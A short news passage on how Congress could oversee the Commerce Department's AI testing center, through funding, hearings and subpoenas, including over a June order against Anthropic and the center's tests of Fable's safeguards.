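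Congress could give the Commerce Department's testing center more money in a spending bill, which Trump would have to sign. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask what evaluations the center still does and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. They may also examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

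A committee could demand the evidence behind the June order against Anthropic, as well as the center's tests of Fable's safeguards. If officials refused, the committee would have to sue, which can take years, or persuade the Justice Department to prosecute members of its own administration. The committee might get some of the same documents sooner from Anthropic.
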